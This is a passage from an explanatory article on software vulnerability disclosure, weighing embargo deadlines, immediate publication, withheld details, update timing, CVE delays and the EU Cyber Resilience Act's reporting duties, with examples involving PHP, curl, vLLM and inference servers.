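Shorter deadlines reduce the chance that someone else finds the vulnerability during the embargo. At the invented rate of 60% a year, a 30-day embargo would fail about 7% of the time instead of 20%. But if the deadline expires before the fix is ready, the vulnerability is published without one, and PHP, with paid staff, needed more than 60 days. The kernel avoids this problem by limiting only the delay after a fix exists. A duplicate report would be another sensible trigger. If a second person reports the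 same vulnerability a week after the first, maintainers have learned that it is easy to find and should move it to the front of the queue.

Publishing at once makes most sense when attackers are already using the vulnerability, when it is too minor to interest them, or when operators can protect themselves without a patch. Curl now publishes its low- and medium-severity reports at once. JFrog's advisory on LMCache let operators protect themselves by closing a port, although it also gave attackers the same information nine days before the fix. Immediate publication makes least sense for a vulnerability like the PHP fault, where few organisations could do anything except switch off their websites.

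**Withholding details** is a compromise between the two. The kernel's rule against posting reproducers is one example. A research paper can also report a total without explaining every finding. Zhao and colleagues described three of GRIEF's faults in depth while further CVE requests were pending. Readers learned that inference servers have this kind of weakness, which may be enough to prompt others to look for it, but they did not get instructions for reproducing each fault. The protection ends when the fix becomes public, because the fix contains most of the missing detail.

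**Faster releases** help under any disclosure policy, if users install them. Google can push small updates directly to Chrome users. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of OCaml and Docker have no such control over the machines that run their software. The same is true of a library like vLLM.

Installing updates quickly is also risky, because attackers sometimes take over a maintainer's account and publish a malicious version. Willison therefore suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release. Waiting protects users from malicious updates but leaves them exposed to vulnerabilities that a genuine update would have fixed. Exempting security releases from the wait would help, but only until attackers started labeling their malicious versions as security releases.

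Delays in assigning CVE numbers can also delay warnings to users. GitHub used to assign rclone a CVE number in two or three days, but by August 2026 it took three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood published fixed versions with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. Until the number arrives, tools that check for known CVEs may not flag the old version as vulnerable.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

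The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets deadlines, but they start when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A report of a vulnerability alone does not trigger them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The notices go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They do not have to be public, so an embargo can continue, though more people will know about the vulnerability.

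The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity. It sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it helps develop the software, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the rules.

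The larger effect on projects may come through the companies that build on them. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code of any fix it has written. For example, a company selling a chatbot built on vLLM could no longer fix its own copy without telling the vLLM maintainers. Maintainers would get more patches, but also more reports to check.
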